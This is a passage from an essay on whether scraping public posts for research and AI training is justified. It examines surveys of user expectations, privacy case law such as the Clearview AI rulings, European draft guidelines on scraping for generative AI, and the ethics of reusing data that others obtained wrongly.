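One good argument for free reuse is that people who post publicly are speaking to strangers, and cannot choose which strangers listen or what they do with what they hear. In 2009 a California court took this view of a young woman's MySpace post about the town of Coalinga. It held that no reasonable person would have expected privacy, because posting had made the text available to "any person with a computer" (quoted in Hartzog). In the court's view, the man who revealed her surname had only given more publicity to something already public.

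Defenders can also point out that norms change with practice. A letter to the *New York Times* in 1902 ridiculed the idea of a right to privacy in public, saying one might as well stop people photographing another man's house or horse. Search engines began copying websites without asking each owner, and most owners came to welcome them. If the norms of the early 1990s had been binding, search engines might never have developed.

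A third argument is that a right to refuse would damage valuable work. A reporter who investigates a politician's old posts cannot depend on the politician's permission. Refusals would also distort research. Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts post abuse, and 80% of the abusers refuse to take part in a study, compared with 20% of everyone else. The study would include 20,000 abusive accounts and 720,000 others, so the researcher would conclude that 2.7% of accounts are abusive when the true figure is 10%.

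These are strong reasons to allow some reuse without consent, but they do not show that anyone has consented. The reporter does not need to claim that the politician accepted the investigation, because the public interest justifies it. A company that sells posts about epilepsy to employers has no comparable justification, so it has to rely on consent it never obtained.

The argument about speaking to strangers also applies better to reading and quoting posts than to copying them in bulk. The MySpace case concerned a single post, not a searchable history of everything its author had written. Search engines, unlike most other scrapers, gave website owners something in return.

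### What Twitter users knew and wanted

In July 2016, 268 people who mainly used public Twitter accounts answered an online survey about academic research on tweets. Some 61% said they had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets. About 43% thought researchers needed the user's permission, although Twitter's policies allowed them to use public tweets without it. Publishing those policies had evidently not been enough to inform people.

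Respondents' feelings depended heavily on how researchers would use a tweet:

| If researchers used one of their tweets... | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| along with millions of others | 21% |
| along with only a few dozen others | 47% |
| and quoted it anonymously | 26% |
| and quoted it with their username | 56% |
| after they had deleted it | 64% |
| without telling them at all | 67% |

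This pattern fits contextual integrity well, since the tweet is equally public in every row except the one about deletion. Nissenbaum reports that two large studies also found that people paid attention to all five of her items when judging short descriptions of data practices.

Of the Twitter users, 65% said that researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. But if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% would agree, only 14% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. A researcher who assumed that most users would not mind would probably have been right, but most apparently wanted to be asked, and using their tweets without permission would have denied them that choice.

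The respondents were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, mostly Americans, with an average age of 32, so they do not represent all Twitter users. They had also just read that people are usually not told when researchers use their tweets, which may have made them less comfortable. The survey was about university research, and it took place years before ChatGPT made AI training a common news topic.

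The 61% figure is more useful for judging old posts. If most users in 2016 did not know that academics studied tweets, it is hard to argue that they accepted AI training by posting. The figure can't be used to estimate current awareness, because many more people must know about scraping today.

### When practice sets the standard

Suppose everyone now expects companies to scrape public posts. They would expect it largely because companies have been doing it. If people's expectations determine what companies may do, a company can gain permission by ignoring objections for long enough.

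Lawyers call this the circularity problem, and it has troubled American courts for decades. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), those courts have treated police surveillance as a search, which usually requires a warrant, when it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. European data protection regulators also consider what people can reasonably expect.

In 1979 the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that officials could enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The Court said it would then have to ask what privacy people ought to have, not what they expected.

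In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether people's privacy expectations follow the law. On 25 June 2014, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The researchers surveyed separate samples of US citizens shortly before the decision, a week after it, and one and two years later. The first sample had 700 people, and the others had up to 1,399.

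Before the decision, respondents on average thought that the police needed a warrant for 66% of the phone searches described to them. The figure was 72% a week after the decision, 66% after one year and 65% after two. Only the 40% of people who said they had heard of the decision showed the brief rise. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that privacy expectations resist change and that long-term circularity is probably a myth.

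That is good evidence about court decisions, but scraping differs in two ways. *Riley* was a single event that most people had not heard of or soon forgot, whereas people encounter company practices every day. The decision also gave people more privacy, while the worry about scraping is that people come to expect less.

Some expectations did fall during the study. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether police practices would violate people's reasonable expectations. Over two years, the average rating fell from 4.03 to 3.75 for remotely switching on a laptop's webcam, and from 2.67 to 2.47 for face recognition at sports events. Kugler and Strahilevitz note that *Riley* cannot explain these changes, because they came too late and went in the wrong direction. Familiarity with the technology might explain them, but so might differences between the samples. Views on tracking cars by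 GPS hardly changed.

At the end of the study's later surveys, the researchers told people about the *Riley* decision and repeated the questions. Among those who had not heard of it, the share of searches thought to need a warrant rose from 67% to 84%. A collector who runs a survey and tells people that "everything has already been scraped" before asking what they expect may mostly be measuring the effect of that sentence.

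Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, argues that the worry is broader than the one the surveys tested. Courts may deny protection because people's expectations have fallen for improper reasons, whether or not a court decision caused the fall. Donelson suggests that courts drop the first step of the *Katz* test, which asks whether the person actually expected privacy, and ask only whether society should recognise such an expectation as reasonable.

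Contextual integrity only partly avoids the problem. Nissenbaum can condemn a practice that everybody expects if it harms people or undermines the purposes of a setting. But she presumes in favour of established norms, and scraping may become one if it continues for long enough. For old posts, we can limit this effect by applying the norms that held when people wrote them. For new posts, it matters whether expectations changed because people came to find scraping useful or because they gave up after their objections were ignored for years.

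### Acceptance and resignation

People who have given up on controlling their data may behave just like people who agree to its collection. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, use the term "digital resignation" for wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They consider it a rational response, since fighting something you cannot change wastes effort. They also argue that routine corporate practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, describe how people learn to accept the accumulation of data as inevitable.

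A leaked email shows Facebook planning to influence what the public regards as normal. In April 2021 the company was facing criticism because attackers had used its feature for importing contacts to obtain the phone numbers of more than 500 million users, which had then appeared on a hacking forum. According to Computing's *Internal email reveals Facebook's plan to 'normalise' data scraping*, the email was dated 8 April and addressed to the company's public relations staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A Facebook representative accidentally sent it to a journalist.

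The email said Facebook expected more scraping incidents. It recommended presenting them as an industry-wide problem and trying to "normalize the fact that this activity happens regularly". Vice's *Facebook Wants to ‘Normalize’ the Mass Scraping of Personal Data* reports that Facebook confirmed the email was genuine. A spokesperson said the email matched the company's public statements, and that Facebook was making unauthorised scraping harder and pursuing those responsible.

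In this case outsiders had scraped Facebook, and the company was defending its security, not its own collection. The phone numbers were not public posts, and Vice found that they included one whose owner had deliberately tried to keep it private. The email is evidence of what Facebook wanted the public to think, but not of whether it succeeded. Still, if companies try to make scraping seem normal, collectors cannot treat the public's lack of surprise as independent evidence of consent.

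Facebook executives also described the phone numbers as "old" because they dated from 2019. Vice replied that people often keep the same number for years, if not decades.

A collector who believes that people accept a new collection can ask them. In the 2016 survey, 29% of the Twitter users said they would opt out of all academic research if they could, and another 25% said it would depend. All of them had public accounts, and nobody could have identified these groups just from the fact that they posted. To find out who objects, the collector would need to contact people before copying anything, describe the intended use, and offer a simple way to refuse. Silence would still be ambiguous, because people who feel helpless may not expect a refusal to work.

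## Check how the law treats information that is already public

The law sometimes allows a collection that people object to, and sometimes forbids one that most of them would not mind. It also varies from place to place. The EU, the UK and Canada regulate the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, even if anyone can already see it. Most general privacy laws in American states exempt information that is already public, so collecting the same posts can be legal in California and illegal in France.

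### Does publication end protection?

American constitutional law comes closest to accepting that earlier publication justifies more. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter had learned the name of a murdered rape victim from indictments available in the courtroom. Georgia made it a crime to publish such a name, and the girl's father sued the station for invading his privacy. The Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for accurately publishing what its own open court records contain, so a state that wants to protect the name has to keep it out of those records.

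*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) went further. A sheriff's department left a report with a rape victim's full name in its press room. A trainee reporter copied the report, and his newspaper published the name, although Florida law and the paper's own policy forbade this. A man then called the victim's mother several times and threatened to rape the victim again, and the victim changed her phone number and moved house. A jury awarded her $100,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. Justice Marshall reasoned, among other things, that punishing a newspaper for spreading information that is already public is unlikely to protect anybody.

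That is the "no added harm" premise, and the facts of the case do not support it very well. Few people would have read a report in a press room, and the threats came after the newspaper printed the name. The ruling is also narrow. Marshall declined to hold that a state may never punish a truthful publication, and he stressed that the newspaper had obtained the name lawfully and that the crime was a matter of public significance. A searchable file of a million people's posts might be lawfully obtained without being a matter of public significance.

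Some privacy laws exempt information that is already public. California's Consumer Privacy Act does not apply to information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, or that came from widely distributed media. This puts a version of the argument into law, because when a company copies a Californian's public posts, she has none of the rights the Act would otherwise give her over them. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) exempts information that the person made public herself or that somebody had a legal duty to publish. Its example is a blogger who puts her own details on social media. British Columbia exempts much less. Its regulations list public registers, directories that people can refuse to appear in, and publications such as magazines, books and newspapers.

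The differences show up when the same woman's information reaches the web in different ways:

| Information | California | India | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own public post | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| A photo a friend posted without asking her | Unclear | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| A newspaper report about her | Exempt | Exempt only if she caused it to appear | Exempt, but the collector still needs a reasonable purpose |
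| A code computed from her face without her knowledge | Not exempt | Unclear | Not exempt |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover all four. It has no general exemption for public information, so a collector needs a legal basis even for copying a politician's posts. Publication matters more for sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The GDPR normally bans the use of such data, but lifts the ban if the person has "manifestly" made the data public. Even then, the collector still needs a legal basis.

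Two American cases that scrapers often cite concern access to websites, not privacy, and neither settles what the people whose profiles are scraped may object to. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping profiles anyone can view probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law, although hiQ later lost to LinkedIn over breach of contract. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out.

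### Clearview and the "public photos" defence

Clearview AI has probably tested the public-information defence before more regulators than any other company. Its founder's claim that the photos it scraped were "in the public domain" has failed in Canada, Australia and much of Europe. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They found that it had no legal basis for scraping people's photos and turning the faces into biometric codes. The fines are hard to enforce because Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that EU law does not apply to it.

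In the UK, the argument about public photos has barely begun. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 for scraping images of UK residents. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, ruling that the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies whose activities lay outside the law's scope. In October 2025, the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision and held that the regulator had jurisdiction, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). According to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*, the lower tribunal must now consider the rest of Clearview's case.

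In the UK, this check may have to wait for the Court of Appeal. An update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, and Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, dates the hearing to 19 to 21 October 2026. UK law applies to a foreign company if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview denies doing this, and says that an order to delete its data could end its business. A victory for Clearview would help other scrapers understand when UK law applies to foreign companies, but not how it treats public photos.

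Canadian courts have dealt with the defence directly. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec jointly found that Clearview had broken privacy law. The three provinces then ordered it to stop collecting images of their residents without consent and to delete those it had. Clearview replied that public blogs and social media pages are "publications", so it did not need consent.

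In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (February 2026), Justice Iyer held for a unanimous Court of Appeal that the commissioner had reasonably rejected this reading. The regulation's examples of publications are magazines, books and newspapers. Their authors create the content, whereas on social media the users do. The other exempt sources are just as narrow. For instance, a telephone directory counts as public only if subscribers can refuse to be listed. The commissioners had also pointed out that if every public web page were a publication, people would lose the control they still have at the source. Deleting a photo from her own page does a person no good if Clearview may keep a copy indefinitely.

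Clearview also lost on whether its purpose was appropriate. British Columbia allows organisations to collect personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioners found that searching faces for the police was unrelated to people's reasons for posting their photos. They also found that it exposed those people to misidentification and data breaches, though the vast majority would never have any connection with a crime. Clearview had agreed to take steps to exclude Illinois residents from its collection, but it said it could not exclude British Columbians and did not explain the difference.

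Alberta defines public information in almost the same way, but a judge there viewed the definition differently. In May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby agreed that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable, so the order against the company stood. But Canadian Lawyer reported that he also found the definition excluded nearly all internet content, including posts by people who had used no privacy settings, and restricted search engines as much as it restricted Clearview. He considered this an unjustified limit on freedom of expression and struck out the list of examples. The law firm WeirFoulds' *Breaking boundaries* predicted that the ruling could affect web scraping generally. In British Columbia, Iyer did not rule on the free-speech argument, because she agreed with the lower court that judges may use the constitution to interpret a provision only if its words are ambiguous.

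The courts of the two provinces therefore agree about Clearview but disagree about others who copy the open web. *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court upheld the findings against the company on 4 December 2026, and that a Quebec court had also ruled against it that year. A scraper who wants to rely on Feasby's broader view of "publicly available" should first check how the December judgment treated that view. The Supreme Court of Canada may also take up the matter. Its docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows that Clearview asked in April for permission to appeal, and it listed no decision as of early June.

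Even in the United States, Clearview has faced lawsuits over its use of public photos. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric identifiers, with no exception for faces in public photos. Clearview had agreed to settle claims from Illinois and elsewhere, but a federal appeals court threw out the settlement in 2026, mainly because the lawyers had not represented everyone involved (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*). According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges also thought the benefits for people outside the favoured states were "meager".

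### Does compiling the information change the answer?

The phrase "practical obscurity" comes from a dispute over one man's criminal record, *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, had asked the FBI for its "rap sheets" on four members of the Medico family. A state commission had said that organised criminals dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of the three who had died but refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles Medico.

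A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. The FBI compiled rap sheets on more than 24 million people from reports by police forces across the country, and generally kept each one until its subject turned 80. The journalists wanted only the entries that were already on public record somewhere. They argued that Medico had almost no interest in keeping the list private because the events had once been public.

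All nine justices sided with the FBI, although two did not accept all of the majority's reasoning. Justice Stevens called the journalists' view a "cramped notion of personal privacy". He saw a vast difference between records that somebody might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The journalists' request also weakened their case, because if the summary had been freely available, they would not have needed to ask the FBI for it.

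Stevens then weighed this privacy interest against the public's interest in disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act exists so that citizens can see what their government is doing, and they would have learned little from Medico's record about the conduct of the FBI or the Defense Department. The Court concluded that privacy outweighs the public interest whenever a third party asks for a private citizen's rap sheet, so agencies need not weigh each case separately.

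Stevens's remark about the journalists' request is a useful test for any dataset. A collector who says that anyone could already have found the information should be able to explain why they need to compile it. A linguist may have a good answer, because they need a million posts in one file to count words and have no interest in looking anybody up. A people-search company would find it harder to answer, because it sells customers a way to avoid the effort of finding the information themselves.

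*Reporters Committee* does not forbid private compilation, though. It interprets a statute about what federal agencies must release, and the decision would not have stopped CBS from sending researchers to every courthouse in Pennsylvania. The same Court could decide *Florida Star* three months later because that case was about punishing a newspaper for printing a record the government had released, while *Reporters Committee* was about the government's refusal to release one. Neither decision restricts American data brokers when they gather records that agencies have already opened to the public. The Court helped them further in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions, partly because creating and sharing information counts as speech.

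A court can also accept the practical obscurity argument after rejecting it. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Ohio held that people awaiting trial had no privacy interest in their police photographs, because these people had already appeared in open court. In *Detroit Free Press v. Department of Justice* (2016), the same court overruled that decision by nine votes to seven, because a booking photo that once appeared in a newspaper for a day could now come up in searches for decades.

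European courts have gone further and restricted a private company that compiled public records. In Finland, anyone can ask the tax office what another person earned. The publisher Satakunnan Markkinapörssi used this right to gather data for its newspaper, *Veropörssi*. In 2002, the paper printed the names and incomes of some 1.2 million people, about a third of all Finnish taxpayers, sorted by municipality and income bracket. A sister company, Satamedia, ran a service that let people text a name and receive that person's income for about €2.

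The companies had first asked the tax authorities for the data in electronic form. When officials asked for more information about how they would use it, the companies withdrew the request and paid people to copy the records by hand at local tax offices. Any Finn could have copied the records this way, but in 2009, after years of litigation, Finland's Data Protection Board forbade Markkinapörssi to process the data on that scale or pass it to the text-message service.

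The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2017, by 15 votes to two. The judges accepted that the data was public but were not persuaded that publishing it in that form and on that scale contributed to a debate of public interest. They held that the right to privacy can cover even neutral, accessible facts if somebody collects and spreads them in bulk. They distinguished the public's interest in access to the tax records from its interest in receiving all of them at once as raw data, "without any analytical input". A journalist who used the same records to show that the rich were paying less tax would have had a much stronger case.

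The reasoning resembles that of *Reporters Committee*, but Stevens was deciding whether the government had to hand over a compilation it had already made. The Strasbourg judges were reviewing a restriction on publishing, which American courts would view with great suspicion. They held only that Finland was entitled to ban this list, not that European countries had to ban such lists.

### Does it matter that others have already collected it?

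By the time Satamedia's text-message service sent out an income, the newspaper *Veropörssi* had already printed it. A Finnish court asked the EU Court of Justice whether data protection law still applied to a file that contained only material the media had already published, in unaltered form. The companies hoped for an exception for such material, which would have exempted the text service because the newspaper had published the incomes first. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that the law still applied, reasoning that otherwise governments and companies could escape the rules by publishing data first.

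The same court reached a related result in *Schrems v. Meta* (2024). The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay. Meta also had data from other companies' apps and websites that pointed to his sexual orientation. The court held that his remark may have made that one statement public, but it did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation to target him with advertisements. A collector therefore cannot justify acquiring a fact about someone from another source by saying that it is already known.

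English judges have drawn a different line, between secrecy and intrusion. Earlier exposure defeats a claim that rests only on secrecy, but it is a weaker defence against a claim about intrusion. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to stop newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer, because the book had already sold around the world and was no longer secret. The court was accepting almost the same argument as "everything you post has already been scraped." But in *PJS v. News Group Newspapers* (2016), the Supreme Court kept an injunction protecting a celebrity whose name American and Scottish publications had already printed and thousands of people had found online. The judges thought that coverage in the English tabloids would still add a great deal of distress, especially for the celebrity's children.

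What regulators let other collectors do can also influence the law. Feasby noticed that Alberta's commissioner had acted against Clearview but not against the many others who collect public information, such as search engines. He inferred, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech says California appeals court*, that some collection of this kind "is not problematic". This helped persuade him that the definition was too strict, but it did not help Clearview. An official's failure to pursue similar cases can show that a rule is badly drafted, but it seldom excuses someone who has broken it.

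### What the European draft guidelines add for AI training

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The EDPB brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and its guidance shapes how they all enforce the GDPR. The guidelines apply to private organisations that train generative models on data from outside sources. The details may change because this version was a draft for public consultation, which closed on 30 October.

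In the draft, the board rejects the idea that posting amounts to consent. Some people do not know that their data is online, and when people publish something on a page open to everyone, the board writes, this "does not mean that the data subjects gave their consent" to scraping. The absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent either. The board thinks consent will rarely work as a legal basis, since a scraper has no relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them all.

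Most developers therefore rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. The developer must pursue a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a conversational assistant. Using the personal data must be necessary, so this condition fails if a less intrusive method would work as well. Finally, the interests of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the developer's. Earlier collection can be relevant to this last condition, known as the balancing test, because regulators consider both the impact on those people and what they could reasonably expect.

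In the draft, the board accepts that after several years of news about generative AI, people may well be aware that others can collect and reuse what they post. But it says this does not mean they expect it "in all situations, for all purposes, for all controllers' interests". A controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. To judge what people expect, the board considers the kind of website, who published the information and whether the site tries to keep crawlers out. As a rule of thumb, people are more likely to expect reuse of what they themselves made visible to everyone. The board adds that telling people about a practice is not enough in itself to make them expect it, which makes it harder for companies to create expectations simply by announcing what they do.

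Four worked examples show how the board would apply this:

- In Example 4, a person uploads data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. The person can reasonably expect developers to scrape it for AI.
- In Example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests against crawlers and says it does not allow AI training on its users' data. The person cannot reasonably expect it.
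- In Example 6, a company gathers public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, without any safeguards against misuse. It cannot rely on legitimate interest.
- In Example 7, a developer of a text model uses only open sources where people clearly chose to publish, respects copyright objections, limits what the model can memorise and repeat, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. The balance will generally favour the developer.

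The voice recordings in Example 6 are as public as the text in Example 7, and somebody else may well have copied both. The outcome depends on what the developer plans to do and how it protects people. Example 4 comes closest to treating awareness as permission to scrape, but it settles only what people can expect. The developer would still have to show necessity and pass the rest of the balancing test.

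One part of the draft favors developers with larger collections. The GDPR normally requires a collector to tell people that it has their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In one of the board's examples, a developer with 20 years of posts and no direct identifiers may publish a general notice instead. In another, a developer that collects the named posts of 5,000 members of a closed group must contact each of them. The distinction makes sense given the effort involved, but it means that people in the largest collections are the least likely to hear about them.

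Under the board's draft, scrapers and developers are in principle each responsible for their own use of the data. A developer who obtains a ready-made dataset of scraped data needs a legal basis for reusing it, even though someone else has already collected it, just as the scraper needs one for scraping it.

The guidelines do not cover data brokers who scrape and hold datasets for others without meaning to train AI models themselves, though these companies did much of the earlier collecting. The board notes that data protection law still applies to the situations it excludes, so brokers must comply without this guidance. EPIC objected in October that the omission ignores businesses that build huge datasets and sell them for many purposes. If brokers get no advice on limiting collection at the start, the advice to developers comes after much of the damage is done. EPIC also wants the board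 to say more firmly when scraping for AI is unlawful, which EPIC thinks is nearly always.

The scraping industry has the opposite worry. In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Sally-Anne Hinfey, chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells scraping tools, argues that the draft makes a site's robots.txt file close to decisive. Platforms write these files, and their users mostly have no say in them. A platform may therefore refuse scrapers even though a user wants the widest possible audience, or not refuse them even though a user wants to be left alone.

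Hinfey is right that a platform's settings are poor evidence of what any particular user wants. But the draft mostly uses them to judge what users could expect, and it gives a block extra weight if users know about it. In Example 5, the platform has also told them in words. Her warning about monopolies is harder to answer. A platform can block every outside crawler and still train on its users' posts, and the draft does not address how organisations use their own data. Strict rules for outsiders may then leave the posts in the hands of the largest platforms, which does little for people who did not want anyone to train on them.

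In May 2025, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram. The ruling came in expedited proceedings and did not finally settle the matter. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. When weighing users' interests, it counted in Meta's favour that the company would use only posts that search engines could find anyway, had removed some direct identifiers, and had given people time to object or make their posts private.

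This is probably the clearest case of European law giving weight to the fact that information is already exposed. The court reasoned, much as a careful collector would, that training would add less harm because search engines could already reach the posts. But Meta also had to let its users opt out. If it had argued only that Google and OpenAI had trained on such posts first, it would still have needed its own legal basis.

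## Decide whether to use data that someone else has already taken

The argument is strongest when nobody copies anything from the web again. Suppose a graduate student uses a published file of a million forum posts, which thousands of others have already downloaded, to study how people write about grief. The student's work puts no extra load on the forum's servers and adds no new facts to the file. Whoever scraped the forum may have wronged the people who posted there, but the student had no part in it.

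Some reuse is harder to justify because it involves new collection. CommonPool, for instance, consists of links to pictures, so its users have to download the pictures from the web again. Reuse can also lead a site to restrict access in ways that affect other people. In August 2025 Reddit said it had caught AI companies taking its posts from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages. According to a report in the Verge, quoted by Willison (2025), Reddit decided to stop the archive from saving its posts, comments and profiles. Historians and journalists therefore lost part of their record of the site.

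The student's file has neither problem. The only possible objection to her using it is that she gains from what somebody else did wrong.

### What people owe when they gain from a wrong

The political philosopher Daniel Butt thinks that even innocent people can owe something to the victims of a wrong they benefit from. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), he imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. One of them secretly diverts the underground river to water her own land. She gets it wrong, ruins her own crop and a neighbour's, and dies. A third farmer, who knew nothing about it, gets the extra water and harvests 400 kilos instead of her usual 200. The fourth works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos, as she does every year.

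The ruined neighbour will starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos. The hard-working farmer can spare them most easily, but Butt thinks the lucky farmer has a special duty to help, because she gained from the act that ruined her neighbour.

Robert Fullinwider objected to this kind of view with a story about a driveway. My neighbour leaves instructions for some builders. While I am on holiday, an enemy of his swaps the instructions, and the builders pave my driveway at my neighbour's expense. Fullinwider says that paying my neighbour would be kind but not required. Butt replies that the story seems convincing because it offers only two choices, paying for everything or paying nothing. If the work cost £500 and I would have paid at most £200 for it, I can give my neighbour £200 and be no worse off than if nothing had happened. Butt limits the duty to pay to that amount, and it normally applies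 only if the wrongdoer can't or won't pay.

His reason is that people who condemn an injustice should want to undo its effects. Refusing to give up what they gained from it, he writes, "undermines the condemnation."

Some people doubt that benefiting from a wrong creates a special duty to put it right. Anyone who condemns a wrong has some reason to want it undone, whether or not they gained from it, so it is unclear why that duty should fall on those who gained. Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* reports that Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also challenges a common argument for such duties. Barry and Wiens (2014) defend the narrower view that beneficiaries owe the victims something only if taking and keeping the benefit helps to sustain the harm. If so, a student who analyses a file privately may owe nothing, while a website that keeps the file online for strangers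 to search probably does owe something.

All these arguments are about people who couldn't avoid the benefit. Someone who downloads a dataset chooses to benefit, so they are in a weaker position than the lucky farmer. Even Fullinwider says that a person who knowingly and willingly benefits from a wrong may be "less than innocent". Goodin and Pasternak argue in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing* that people who form certain intentions to profit from a wrong do wrong themselves, even if they couldn't have avoided the benefit.

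Motives may matter too. In *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Unterreiner points out that an anti-smoking charity raises more money when smokers die, yet nobody thinks it should give the money back. He argues that what people owe depends on whether they use the victims' suffering to profit themselves. A researcher who uses a leaked file to warn the people in it therefore owes less than a company that uses it to find customers.

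Butt's limit is hard to apply to a large dataset. Suppose a company saves £50,000 by using a scraped file of a million people's posts instead of asking permission. It owes them at most £50,000, or 5p each, and sending each payment would cost more than that. The company could do more good by spending the money on finding and removing the posts of people who object.

### Medical results obtained by atrocity

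The best-known dispute about using wrongly obtained results concerns Nazi medicine. Scraping is nowhere near as grave, but the dispute is useful here because doctors and ethicists have spent decades working out when, if ever, anyone may use such material.

In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp, led by Sigmund Rascher, forced about 300 prisoners into tanks of ice water to study how long German airmen could survive in the sea. At least 80 died. Hypothermia researchers cited the results for decades afterwards, because no ethical experiment could cool people that far. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, wanted to republish the data in full to help rescuers. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* would not print the data.

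People who favoured using the data said that refusing could not help the dead and might lead to more deaths. Opponents said that citing Rascher treated a torturer as a colleague, hurt the survivors, and might encourage others to think that good results would excuse their methods.

People had argued for years about whether it was ethical to use the results. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger changed the debate with a review in the same journal, which indicated that the results were probably worthless. He found no orderly plan for the experiments, contradictions between the reports, and evidence of falsified data. He concluded that scientists should reject the results on scientific grounds alone.

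The Pernkopf atlas is harder to dismiss because surgeons still admire the detail of its anatomical paintings, and some who operate on small nerves still consult it, although it is out of print. Eduard Pernkopf, who produced it, was a committed Nazi who became dean of the University of Vienna's medical school in 1938. A university investigation in the 1990s found that his institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 people executed under the Nazis, and some of the paintings probably show them.

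One of them, Susan Mackinnon, asked ethicists whether she should use the paintings. Joseph Polak, a rabbi who survived the Holocaust as a child, answered in 2017 that Jewish law would generally allow a surgeon to use them to save a life or relieve suffering, as long as everyone is told what the paintings are.

People who would permit some use of such material disagree about the details, but they tend to ask for four things:

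- the results are scientifically sound
- nobody can get the same knowledge in an acceptable way
- the use serves an important purpose, such as saving lives
- users say openly where the material came from and acknowledge the victims

Some institutions have refused to use such data even for a serious purpose. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency was studying the dangers of phosgene, a poisonous gas used in making plastics. After some of the agency's scientists protested, its head barred staff from using data from Nazi experiments on prisoners.

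Rascher's victims were tortured and killed, whereas most people whose posts were scraped into a dataset never notice any harm. A study of spelling therefore doesn't need to save lives to justify using a file of posts.

They also differ in kind, in ways that make reusing scraped posts harder to justify. Most people who wrote posts are alive and many could be asked for permission, unlike the people in Pernkopf's paintings. A file of names and posts can expose someone each time a stranger opens it, whereas the Dachau experiments ended long ago. People who download datasets may also encourage others to scrape more, but surgeons who consult the atlas do not cause anyone to make another.

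The condition about alternatives is also harder to meet. No ethical experiment could replace the Dachau measurements, but developers of language models often have other text to use. In November 2024 the French company Pleias released Common Corpus, with just over two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from old books, government documents, code and other openly licensed sources. Willison welcomed it but doubted that any such collection was entirely free of licensing problems. Text that anyone may copy can also contain private information, such as the details of a divorce in a court record.

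### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

Dataset creators sometimes take their data down after criticism. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined what happened to two datasets that disappeared from their official websites in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of web photos of celebrities and other people. DukeMTMC held video of people walking around Duke University's campus. The researchers read a sample of about 20% of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it.

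| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in 2020 papers, in the 20% sample | 54 | 73 |
| Original still available | Yes, on two sharing sites | Not found |
| Derived datasets that still offered original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories that still offered trained models | 20 | None found |

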